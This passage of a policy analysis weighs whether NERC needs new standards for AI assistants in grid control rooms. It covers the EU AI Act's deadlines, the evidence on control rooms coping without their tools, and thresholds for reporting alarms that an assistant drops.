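The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind. A grid operator buying an assistant should check which date now applies, and can write the same duties into its contract in the meantime.

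### Whether NERC needs new rules

People who think the existing standards are enough can argue that they place duties on the operator, not the software. A transmission operator has to monitor its grid, assess it every half hour and correct any breach of limits, whether it uses paper, a state estimator or a language model. It cannot excuse a violation by blaming the tool. Leaving the software unspecified is a strength, because rules about particular software go out of date quickly. If NERC started on a standard for language models in 2026 and took as long as it did over real-time tools, the standard would take effect in about 2035.

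Some evidence also suggests that control rooms cope well with losing their tools. T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* describes a joint review that included visits to nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators. The review concluded that redundant systems had prepared operators for limited losses of their main tools or data. Nine organisations is a small sample, and those that agree to take part may be better prepared than the rest. More importantly, the review concerned tools and data that operators have lost or know to be degraded, so it is weak evidence about how they would cope with a faulty assistant that appears to be working.

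The case for new rules is that failures could go unnoticed under the existing ones. A duty to monitor the grid gives a company good reason to choose its AI assistant carefully, but does not require it to measure how many alarms the assistant drops, retest the assistant after the supplier changes the model, or report near misses. A lack of reported failures would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant is reliable. Aviation and nuclear power learn a great deal from events that did no harm, and NERC's lessons on EMS failures show that the grid industry can too.

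New standards need not take years to write. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported in July that FERC had ordered NERC to file standards for data centres and other large computing loads. NERC had submitted its proposal by November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Those four months compare well with the years that the alarm monitor took, although a filed proposal is not yet a rule in force. The proposed standards also treat data centres as users of electricity and do not cover AI in control rooms.

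The argument for new rules is persuasive for reporting and records but much less so for the design of assistants, where too little is known to prescribe anything. NERC could make the present standards cover an assistant by defining the alarm processor as every program between SCADA and the operator's screen or loudspeaker. It would still need a threshold for reports. If a control room received 100 summaries a day and 1% lacked a critical alarm, reporting every omission would mean a report a day, and people would soon stop reading the reports. Limiting reports to critical alarms that stayed hidden for 30 minutes would include the 14:00 case and exclude most trivial ones.

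NERC could try this first in its voluntary programme, without waiting for a new standard. But companies may not take part, as happened with reports of lost state estimators after 2019.
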